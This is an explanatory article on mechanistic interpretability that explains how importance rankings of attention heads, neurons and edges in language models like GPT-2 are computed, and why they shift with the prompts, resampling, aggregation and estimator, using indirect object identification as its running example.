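# Why rankings of important components in neural networks change with the prompts, the seed and the method

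## What is a component-importance ranking, and how is agreement between two rankings measured?

A component-importance ranking orders the parts of a neural network by how much each contributes to a particular behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use these rankings to choose which parts to study, because even a small language model has tens of thousands of parts, far too many to study by hand. They usually start by giving every part of one kind an importance score, then sort the scores and keep the highest-scoring parts for closer study. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the scoring step component attribution, and defines it as a function that assigns each component a number for a given model output.

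A researcher's later conclusions depend on that list, which often comes out differently when the search is repeated. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew their prompts 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. The resulting sets of components had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Whether 0.56 is bad depends on what researchers score, how they score it, and how much overlap chance alone would produce.

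### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field still commonly study, the vector has 768 entries. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream.

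Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern in the vector and add a fixed vector of their own in proportion. If one leaves out biases and normalisation steps, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, do, the final vector is a plain sum:

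final vector = token embedding + Σ (outputs of all heads) + Σ (outputs of all MLP blocks)

Because it is a sum, one can delete or replace a single term and rerun the later layers. The scoring methods below all build on this.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks containing 36,864 neurons in total. A researcher can also score edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give 32,491 edges for this model. This total counts an edge from every component to every later one, with three separate inputs per head (the query, key and value, which determine where the head reads from and what it copies). Of these edges, 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. Scoring a head or neuron separately at each token position greatly increases the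 number of items to rank. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that most of this literature still uses. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames filled with random names, places and objects.

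The usual output measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the measure is

L(x) = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

for a prompt x. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), on the same task and model, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%. The two figures probably measure different things, since "Mary" can beat "John" and still lose to some third word.

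Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability because components add to logits, and the same addition can change a probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels out the effects of components that raise both names' logits equally.

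Most scoring methods need a second prompt for contrast. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. No name then occurs twice, so "Mary" and "John" become roughly equally likely and L falls to about zero. Below, x is the original, or clean, prompt and x′ is its corrupted version.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information on and steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while two negative name mover heads lower the score of the right answer. Researchers call such a subset of components and edges a circuit when they claim that it carries out a behaviour.

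### Scoring one component

Here, c(x) is what component c outputs on prompt x, and L(x; c ← a) is the logit difference when the researcher overwrites that output with a.

The oldest method is ablation, which replaces the output with something uninformative:

score = L(x; c ← 0) − L(x), or L(x; c ← average of c) − L(x)

A large negative number means the model depended on the component. Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later layers may rely on the component's average output. This is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. An average over IOI prompts would have kept the information those prompts all share, including that a name repeats.

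Activation patching takes the replacement from the contrasting prompt, and it runs in two directions. One can corrupt a single component in a clean run, which practitioners call noising:

score = L(x; c ← c(x′)) − L(x)

Or one can restore a single component in a corrupted run, called denoising. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the gain by the whole gap between the two prompts:

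score = [L(x′; c ← c(x)) − L(x′)] / [L(x) − L(x′)]

A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Suppose L is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If restoring one head raises L on the corrupted prompt to 0.7, that head scores 0.7/3.5 = 0.2.

Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, so the two can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupt. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one helps, and corrupting only one does no harm. Real models contain the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, backup heads that normally do little took over part of the job. This self-repair makes the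 original heads look less important than they are.

Patching is exact but slow, since every component needs its own run on every prompt. A screen of 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the noising scores at once:

score ≈ (c(x′) − c(x)) · ∂L/∂c, with the gradient taken at x

The gradient ∂L/∂c gives the rate at which L changes as the component's output changes slightly in each direction. Multiplying it by the actual change in output estimates the effect on L, assuming L changes linearly with the output. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effect of every component. For an edge, the same formula uses the change in the sending component's output and the gradient at the receiving component's input.

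The straight-line assumption often fails. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated with true patching scores in a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak fit (R² = 0.27). One cause is saturation. When an attention weight is already close to its maximum, a slight change barely affects it, so the gradient is almost zero, even though swapping the whole activation could matter a great deal.

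Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over m points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

score ≈ (c(x′) − c(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂c, taken at inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

The method blends token vectors because there is no sentence halfway between one with "John" and one with "Sally". Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Their version also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. Plain attribution patching cannot use this measure, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched clean run, so its gradient there is also zero.

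Learned masks take another route and score all edges together. Each edge e gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the input to each component becomes

Σ [m · clean output + (1 − m) · corrupted output]

over its incoming edges. An optimiser then adjusts the masks to minimise

(loss of task performance) + λ · (average mask value)

where λ sets the price of keeping an edge. After training, the masks settle near 0 or 1. The score of an edge therefore depends on which other edges survive, which is not so for any of the one-at-a-time scores. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies the idea to a 13-billion-parameter code model, at the price of 32 high-end GPUs. Some variants fill the gaps with zeros in place of corrupted outputs.

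### From scores to a list

With any of the one-at-a-time methods, a screen scores each component on each prompt pair, averages the scores over the pairs, sorts the averages, and cuts the list off somewhere. Méloux and colleagues describe this as statistical estimation, in which the screen uses the few hundred or few thousand prompts at hand to estimate each component's average score over all prompts that could express the task.

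Researchers can carry out each step in different ways. Most rank by absolute value, because otherwise the negative name mover heads would land at the bottom of the list despite their large effect. They can take the absolute value before or after averaging over prompts. A head that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half scores 2 if they take it before averaging and 0 if they take it after. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution by taking the absolute value after averaging, but estimate it by taking the absolute value before, to avoid missing components whose estimates would cancel out.

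The cut-off varies just as much. Syed and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring edges, the top-k set. Zhang and Nanda keep heads whose effect is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Hanna and colleagues add edges by a greedy search, then test the resulting circuit's faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They express the result as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is now the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. They aimed to recover at least 85% on this measure with 1 to 2% of the edges.

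### Measuring agreement

Two rankings of the same N components can agree over their whole length or only at the top. Rank correlations measure the first. Spearman's ρ uses the distance d between a component's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Kendall's τ is the share of component pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and averages 0 for unrelated rankings.

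For the top of the list the usual measure is the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection-over-union:

J(A, B) = (members in both sets) / (members in either set)

The Jaccard index, J, is lower than most people expect for a given overlap. If two sets of k members share s of them, then J = s/(2k − s), and the shared fraction is s/k = 2J/(1 + J). The average from Méloux and colleagues, J = 0.56, therefore corresponds to a shared fraction of roughly 72%, which is not exact because their circuits vary in size.

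Chance agreement on J is not zero. Two random sets of k out of N share k²/N members on average, which gives

J by chance ≈ k/(2N − k)

Two random top-10 sets from 144 heads share 0.7 heads on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.04. Nearly half of all such pairs share no head, and only about 2% share three or more. An overlap of three heads is therefore hard to attribute to chance, even though its index of 0.18 looks low. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) gives the same baseline for sets defined by percentage, 0.0152 for two random top-3% sets. The baseline rises with the share of components kept, reaching one third when each set contains half the heads.

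Correlation and overlap can come apart almost completely, as three made-up re-rankings of 144 heads show.

| Second ranking | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Jaccard, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Ranks 1–10 trade places with ranks 11–20 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Top 10 unchanged, other 134 shuffled | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1 |

In the middle row, no head moves more than ten places, a small shift in a list of 144, but a researcher who studies only the top ten would study ten completely different heads depending on the ranking. The last row is closer to what one should expect when a few heads account for most of the effect. The remaining heads then have scores near zero, so their order is mostly noise, and a correlation gives that noise the same weight as the order at the top of the list.

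The Jaccard index has its own weakness: when it compares top-10 lists, a head that falls from rank 10 to rank 11 counts the same as one that falls to rank 144. Yang and colleagues therefore add an intermediate measure, the average position of one ranking's top members in the other ranking. In their comparison of three kinds of head, the top 10% by one score ranked on average around the top 20% by a second score, but only around the top 50% by a third.

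### Why two rankings differ

Low agreement can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Sampling noise comes from using a limited number of prompts, and adding more reduces it. A component's score changes from prompt to prompt even when computed exactly. For edges in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found a standard deviation often near half the mean. With that much variation, an average over 100 prompts is still uncertain by about 5%, so components whose averages are closer than that can easily swap ranks. A bootstrap estimates this noise by repeating the analysis on datasets drawn with replacement from the original one.

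Using more prompts does not make two rankings agree if they measure different things. Patching finds the components that handle the difference between x and x′, so changing x′ can change which components score high. If x′ replaces the second "John" with "Sally", a head that only signals that a name comes next behaves the same in both runs and scores near zero. If x′ is a sentence without names, the same head may score high. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the second "John" with the other name to adding random noise to its vector. When they scored heads by the probability of the right answer, the replacement identified three of the four S-inhibition heads and the noise identified only two. A different output measure or task wording can shift a ranking in the same way, and with enough prompts each version converges on its own ranking. Gradient-based scores add another error that averaging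 does not remove, because the straight-line estimate can be off in the same direction on every prompt.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations meet the chosen criteria equally well, however much data there is. It matters when a researcher picks a set of components and calls it the mechanism. It does not affect a one-at-a-time patching score, which has a definite value once the prompts and the measure are fixed. Chen and colleagues looked for incompatible explanations by training masks with a penalty on reusing edges from an earlier solution. They found two subgraphs of GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both solve IOI on every test prompt but share only 96 edges, an index of 0.041. They call this close to chance. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, an index of 0.019, so the actual overlap is small but about double the chance level.

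Adding prompts is the simplest way to start telling these causes apart. Disagreement from sampling noise shrinks as the dataset grows, while disagreement from a changed question stops shrinking at some point and disappears only when both rankings use the same contrast, measure and wording. If different sets of components still keep appearing after both steps, non-identifiability becomes a serious possible explanation, though Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results are consistent with it but do not prove it.

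## How much does a ranking depend on which prompts are sampled and how their scores are averaged?

A name mover head might add 1.4 to the logit difference in a sentence about Mary and John, but only 0.6 in a sentence about Paul and Lisa. One can treat such a per-prompt score as a random variable with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over all the prompts that could express the task. A ranking should follow μ, but with n prompts it follows averages, which typically miss μ by

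standard error = σ / √n

Statisticians who rank schools, hospitals or journals face the same problem. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) notes that an estimated ranking is most likely to be wrong where the true values are close together. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) reports that practitioners typically give ranks without any measure of uncertainty, and Méloux and colleagues make the same complaint about interpretability research.

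Part of the variation comes from the contrasting prompt, since any third name can replace the second "John". If a researcher scores each of n prompts against r corrupted versions, then

variance of the average = (σ_p² + σ_c²/r) / n

where σ_p² is the variance between prompts and σ_c² the variance between corrupted versions of one prompt. For a fixed budget of n × r comparisons, this is smallest at r = 1. It is therefore better to spend extra runs on new prompts than on more contrasts for the old ones.

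### How often two heads swap places

Take two heads with mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9. The stronger head comes first unless its average over the sampled prompts happens to fall below the other's. With 100 prompts the difference between the two averages is roughly normally distributed, with a standard error of

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / √100

where ρ is the correlation between the two heads' scores across prompts. If the scores are independent and each standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is 0.067. The true gap of 0.1 is then about 1.5 standard errors, and the heads swap places in about 7% of samples. If each standard deviation equals the mean, they swap in about 23%. Two researchers with separate samples would disagree about the order more often than that, 13% and 35% of the time, because either of them could have the wrong one.

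Screens nearly always score both heads on the same prompts, so a prompt that raises both scores equally does not change their order. Assuming that the two scores are independent would be reasonable if each head had its own prompts.

| Correlation between the heads' scores | Swaps if σ is half the mean | Swaps if σ equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11% | 27% |
| 0 | 7% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% |
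| 0.9 | under 0.01% | 1% |

Some evidence suggests that the scores of top components are positively correlated across prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared prompts on which a model shows a behaviour strongly with prompts on which it shows it weakly. The highest-scoring edges scored much higher on the strong prompts, while edges further down barely changed. If the top edges rise and fall together, their order should be steadier than if their scores varied independently. Self-repair could have the opposite effect. If a backup head does more on the prompts where a name mover does less, their scores are negatively correlated and they swap places in the ranking more often.

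Adding prompts lowers the swap rate, but slowly. In the independent case, reducing it to 1% takes about 245 prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean and about 980 if it equals the mean. Halving the gap between the heads quadruples both prompt counts.

These calculations also assume that the prompts are drawn independently. A thousand prompts from 15 templates may carry much less information than a thousand unrelated sentences if scores depend heavily on the template.

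### Why a cut-off makes it worse

A top-10 list keeps the same members if ranks 3 and 4 swap, but if ranks 10 and 11 swap, one head replaces another and the Jaccard index between the old and new lists falls from 1 to 9/11, or 0.82. Three such replacements lower it to 7/13, or 0.54.

How many exchanges to expect depends on how crowded the scores are near the cut-off. Let s be the standard error of each average, and g the gap between the true means of neighbouring components in that region. If the gaps are even and the errors independent, then each of two lists from separate samples contains, on average, about

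0.56 · s/g

members that the other lacks (the constant is 1/√π). If neighbours are a full standard error apart, that is about half a member. If ten components crowd into one standard error, it is 5.6 members, and two top-20 lists then have a Jaccard index of about 0.56, even though every average is close to its true value.

Wu and colleagues build circuits with the greedy method of Hanna and colleagues, which collects a target number of edges and then prunes any edge left without a parent or a child in the circuit. When an edge falls below the cut-off, the method can therefore also prune edges that were connected to the output only through it.

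Geneticists faced the same problem earlier when they tried to identify genes whose activity predicts how a cancer will develop. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets with 1,372 samples and built gene lists from subsets of different sizes. The overlap between independently built lists grew with the sample size but averaged only 16.56% at 600 samples. Selecting the important edges in a model with tens of thousands of them is a similar problem, although a researcher who can generate prompts at will can enlarge the sample much more easily than one who has to find patients.

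### What happened when researchers redrew the prompts

Méloux and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 Meta model with about a billion parameters. They tested the models on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. In subject–verb agreement, the model has to choose a verb form that fits a singular or plural noun, and in Greater-Than it has to complete a date range with a year later than the first one. They scored edges by attribution patching with integrated gradients and repeated the whole search under each of three kinds of change.

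The average overlap of 0.56 came from their 100 bootstrap datasets. Generating new datasets for each task gave a mean Jaccard index of 0.790, and paraphrasing the prompts in a separate test gave 0.799. They measured quality by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. This error averaged 0.440 for the bootstrap, 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases.

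It would be odd if rewording prompts changed a circuit less than resampling them, and the averages are not directly comparable because they cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, which they considered too simple, so that task counts towards the first two averages but not the third. The separate results for each model and task are more informative.

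| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama base | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama base | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb, Llama base | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
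| Subject–verb, Llama instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Without the subject–verb task, the mean Jaccard index is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The bootstrap looks even worse than it did with that task included. The apparent advantage of paraphrases in circuit error almost disappears, since the error is 0.15 for paraphrases and 0.16 for new datasets.

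The perfect agreement in the last row is trivial because GPT-2's circuits on that task consist of a single edge under the standard settings, so the index can only be 0 or 1. This also weakens Méloux and colleagues' conclusion that the larger Llama models have less stable circuits than GPT-2. IOI is the only other task for which they report GPT-2. The bootstrap results there support their conclusion, with an index of 0.67 for GPT-2 against 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models, but on new datasets GPT-2 and the base Llama model score almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.86.

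### Does drawing with replacement lower the overlap?

A bootstrap dataset of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the original prompts, many of them more than once. Two bootstrap averages still differ by about as much as two averages from fresh datasets of the same size, so the duplicates don't make rankings based on averages less stable.

If anything, the bootstrap should overstate how well rankings agree, because it treats the averages in the original dataset as the true ones. Suppose two heads have exactly the same mean effect. Two fresh datasets will order them differently half the time. But in any one dataset, one head will be ahead by chance, and every bootstrap sample is drawn from that dataset. Averaged over possible datasets, two bootstrap samples from the same dataset will disagree about the order only a third of the time.

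*Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) describes simple bootstrap intervals for ranks as too narrow when journals are tied or nearly tied, and *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using them at all. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) proposes drawing fewer observations in each bootstrap sample than the original dataset contains. In its ranking of schools, the intervals became 58% wider on average when each sample was 35.5% of the original size.

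The prompts themselves are a more likely reason that Méloux and colleagues found less agreement under the bootstrap than on new datasets, since resampling with replacement does not explain it. They describe the bootstrap circuits as less faithful, but the circuits they found on the original, unresampled prompts have nearly the same errors (0.65 for the base Llama model on IOI, 0.69 for the instruct model and 0.11 for GPT-2). The original IOI prompts apparently give poor Llama circuits even without resampling, while the generated prompts give much better ones. Comparing the bootstrap with new datasets therefore changes both where the prompts come from and how they are drawn. A difference in the number of prompts would also matter, since four times as many would halve the standard error.

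Wu and colleagues avoided this confusion by sampling from a single pool of about 10,000 prompts for each task. They drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement and compared the four resulting circuits in pairs. They analysed each template separately because they found that different templates engage different circuits. They report that circuits from the same template were highly similar in most cases. This suggests that sampling noise is manageable with 1,000 prompts from the same template, at least for the models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

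### Sum against median

Summing the scores over prompts gives the same ranking as averaging them, because each sum is the average times the number of prompts. The median can give a different ranking. Suppose head A adds 10 to the logit difference on one prompt in ten and nothing on the others, while head B adds 0.5 on every prompt. A ranks first by the mean (1.0 to 0.5), but B ranks first by the median (0.5 to 0). Sampling more prompts won't remove this disagreement, because the mean reflects a component's total contribution and the median reflects its contribution on a typical prompt.

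The mean and the median both have drawbacks. The mean gives more weight to prompts with extreme scores, including those on which the model shows the behaviour most strongly. The median ignores specialized components, such as a head that works in only a minority of the templates. It also needs about 57% more prompts than the mean for the same precision when scores are normally distributed, though it can be more precise when they are heavy-tailed.

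Méloux and colleagues compared the two and did not change the other settings. The number of shared edges below is calculated from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices they report.

| Task and model | Edges with sum | Edges with median | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| IOI, Llama base | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0.38 |
| IOI, Llama instruct | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.18 |
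| Subject–verb, Llama base | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.92 |
| Subject–verb, Llama instruct | 25 | 21 | 21 | 0.84 |
| Greater-Than, Llama instruct | 16 | 10 | at most 3 | at most 0.13 |

Choosing between the median and the sum made no difference in GPT-2. For subject–verb agreement, the sum circuit contains the whole median circuit, but for the instruct model on the other two tasks, the two circuits have little in common. Either a skewed distribution of scores, like head A's, or a few unusual prompts could explain the lack of overlap.

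If researchers divide each prompt's effect by its clean-to-corrupted gap before averaging, a prompt with a gap close to zero can produce a very large value and dominate the average. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, the distance of such a fraction from 1, and found a value of about 20 for one prompt when most prompts from the same template were close to 0. As the circuit for that prompt grew from 31 edges, its unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 to around 80. They traced such extremes mainly to the division. Without it, prompts with small gaps tended to have smaller errors than the others. Summing the numerators and denominators separately over all prompts before dividing avoids the problem.

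### What the scoring estimate adds

Approximation error adds to the real variation between prompts. For GPT-2 small on IOI, Méloux and colleagues found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean) above 1 for attribution patching, against about 0.5 for exact patching. The gradient-based estimates from attribution patching had smaller standard deviations than the exact scores, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor. In the example of the two heads, raising the coefficient from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of a swap from 7% to 23%, although the actual chance for any pair depends on how the estimates are correlated.

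A better estimate can reduce this noise. Where integrated gradients multiply an average gradient by the total change in output, Wu and colleagues use conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each step along the path by the change that happens during that step:

Σ (gradient at step k) · (change in output during step k)

In a two-step example, the gradient is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second, and the component's output changes by 0 and then by 1. Integrated gradients give 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Conductance gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct because the component's output changed only in the step where it had no effect. In their resampling experiments, conductance produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients. They attribute this to a theorem that conductance ranks branches in the same order as exact patching when the branches add up, while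 integrated gradients may not. However, the theorem concerns correct order, not stability, and a method can be consistently wrong, so only the experiments support the claim of better stability.

When Méloux and colleagues changed the estimator but kept the data fixed, the circuits changed considerably. For GPT-2 on IOI, integrated gradients gave a circuit of 20 edges. A variant that interpolates between activations instead of between input vectors gave five edges, only one of which was among those 20. Plain attribution patching gave 12 edges, nine of them among the 20, and an estimator that averages just the two endpoint gradients gave 19, with 16 among the 20.

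For the base Llama model on IOI, that two-endpoint estimator produced a circuit of 448 edges, and integrated gradients produced one of seven. All seven edges are in the larger circuit. The Jaccard index is only 0.016 because the circuits differ so much in size, and that is the highest value possible for sets of these sizes.

### Small circuits that do not work well

Many of these low overlaps come from circuits that hardly reproduce the model's behaviour. For the instruct model on IOI, the seven combinations of settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges with errors between 0.69 and 0.82. Their overlap with a six-edge reference circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. In circuits this small, adding or removing one shared edge changes the index a lot.

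Five of the seven used the same kind of corruption and differed only in the estimator or in whether they used the median. All five had an error of 0.69, whichever edges they contained. Perhaps the choice of a few edges barely matters when nearly the whole model runs on corrupted input. The base model's results fit this explanation, since increasing the number of edges from 7 to 448 lowered its error only from 0.65 to 0.59.

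GPT-2's errors of about 0.1 look much better, but its five-edge and 20-edge circuits score equally well and share one edge. The faithful circuits that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 had roughly 325 to 650 edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a similar need for larger circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It compared integrated gradients with ACDC, an automated method that tests edges by removing them one at a time. When matched in size to ACDC's circuits, the integrated-gradient circuits reached only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's reached 79 to 99%.

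Even so, the selected edges are not random. Two random sets of seven edges from a graph the size of GPT-2's would almost never share even one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied analytic choices, including which prompts a random seed selects, and compared the resulting circuits with random sets of equal size. Instability was 0.27 for the circuits and 0.42 for the random sets. The rankings contain information about the model, but an overlap of 0.2 between two six-edge circuits that both fail is weak evidence that the model's mechanism is unstable. A high overlap would not prove that a circuit works either, since Hanna and colleagues found that overlap does not always imply faithfulness.

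### Stronger and weaker corruption

Méloux and colleagues also replaced the contrasting prompts with random noise added to the token vectors of GPT-2 small, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. On IOI and Greater-Than, more noise generally increased circuit error and reduced overlap. Above 0.5, however, the circuits became more stable again but performed poorly, so choosing the amplitude by stability alone could produce a reproducible but bad circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest an amplitude of around 0.2 as a stress test, where the relative variation in overlap and error peaked and the average error was still fairly low.

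### Unstable estimates and stable cores

Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability of an estimator from non-identifiability, which means that there is more than one right answer. An estimator can be unstable even when there is only one. When there are several, a stable procedure might return the same one every time without showing that the others exist.

Under resampling, the overlaps between GPT-2's circuits clustered around several values. The researchers took this as a possible sign of several distinct solutions, but a single edge close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern if the edges that depend on it enter and leave the circuit together.

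They also concede that a stable functional core may exist inside a changing periphery, and their results for GPT-2 on IOI offer some support. Three combinations of settings gave the same 20 edges. Two others kept 18 and 16 of them, so at least 14 edges appear in all five circuits. But the variant that interpolates between activations kept only one of the 20, so the core is not stable under every choice of settings.

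A mean Jaccard index cannot show whether such a core exists. Suppose every circuit has 20 edges, of which 14 are always the same and six are new each time. Any two circuits then share 14 edges, and the index is 0.54. Circuits of 20 edges drawn at random from a fixed pool of about 29 would also share 14 on average, with no permanent edges. Counting how often each edge appears over 100 bootstrap runs distinguishes the two cases. If there is a core, its 14 edges appear in every run, but if the edges are drawn at random, each edge in the pool appears in about 70 runs.

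## Do different wordings and datasets for the same task pick out the same components?

Suppose a researcher scores four heads on equal numbers of prompts from two templates, A and B. The effects below are made up.

| Head | Effect on A | Effect on B | Pooled mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| W | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

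Head Z ranks first by the pooled mean, although it leads on neither template. The order also depends on the mix of templates. X overtakes Z if more than 60% of the prompts come from template A, and Y overtakes Z if fewer than 40% do. Adding prompts in the same proportions only makes the researcher more confident in the same order. The pooled mean correctly measures which head contributes most over the whole dataset, but it misleads a researcher who takes it as a description of how the model handles a prompt, because Z isn't the leading head on any of them.

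Head W's positive and negative effects cancel in the pooled mean, so it ranks last by that measure, but it ranks first by absolute values. It could be a head that always favours the first name. If John gives Mary the drink, favouring the first name helps when the prompt begins "When Mary and John" and hurts equally when it begins "When John and Mary".

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what a screen does with prompts that the model handles in different ways. Besides IOI, they used simple sums, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and their boxes, such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They scored edges by attribution patching with integrated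 gradients and kept the top 5%. Each screen used 600 prompts, either all from one task or half from each of two.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for sums and entity binding were nearly useless for each other's task. On the usual faithfulness scale, where 1 means that a circuit matches the full model, the sums circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on sums. The circuit from the mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on sums, the same as the dedicated circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.60. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

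The screen mostly merged the sums and entity-binding lists. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared only with the sums circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. The screen could merge the lists because the cut-off let in many edges: 5% of GPT-2's edges is about 1,600, and the larger models have around a million edges in total. In the made-up example, a list of one head contains only Z, while a list of three ranked by the pooled mean contains X, Y and Z.

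This can happen even when the mixture is unbalanced. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion in GPT-2, 30% IOI prompts were enough to recover 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's faithfulness. But tasks don't always merge. With plain attribution patching, the mixed circuit for sums and entity binding scored 0.71 on sums and only 0.08 on entity binding, so sums had largely displaced entity binding.

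The 28% of edges found in both dedicated circuits also sets a minimum overlap between those circuits. Since all the circuits are the same size, the Jaccard index of the two must be at least 0.28/1.72, or 0.16, compared with 0.026 for random sets of this size. Two circuits can therefore overlap about six times as much as expected by chance and still fail at each other's task.

### Variants of a single task

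Sums and entity binding use different circuits, as expected for different tasks. It is less obvious whether the prompts in a dataset that looks uniform share a circuit. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks, each changing only one property. For IOI, they swapped the order of the names, made the sentence passive, added a third name or a filler sentence, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For entity binding, they changed the number of boxes, the punctuation, the labels, or the position of the requested box in the list.

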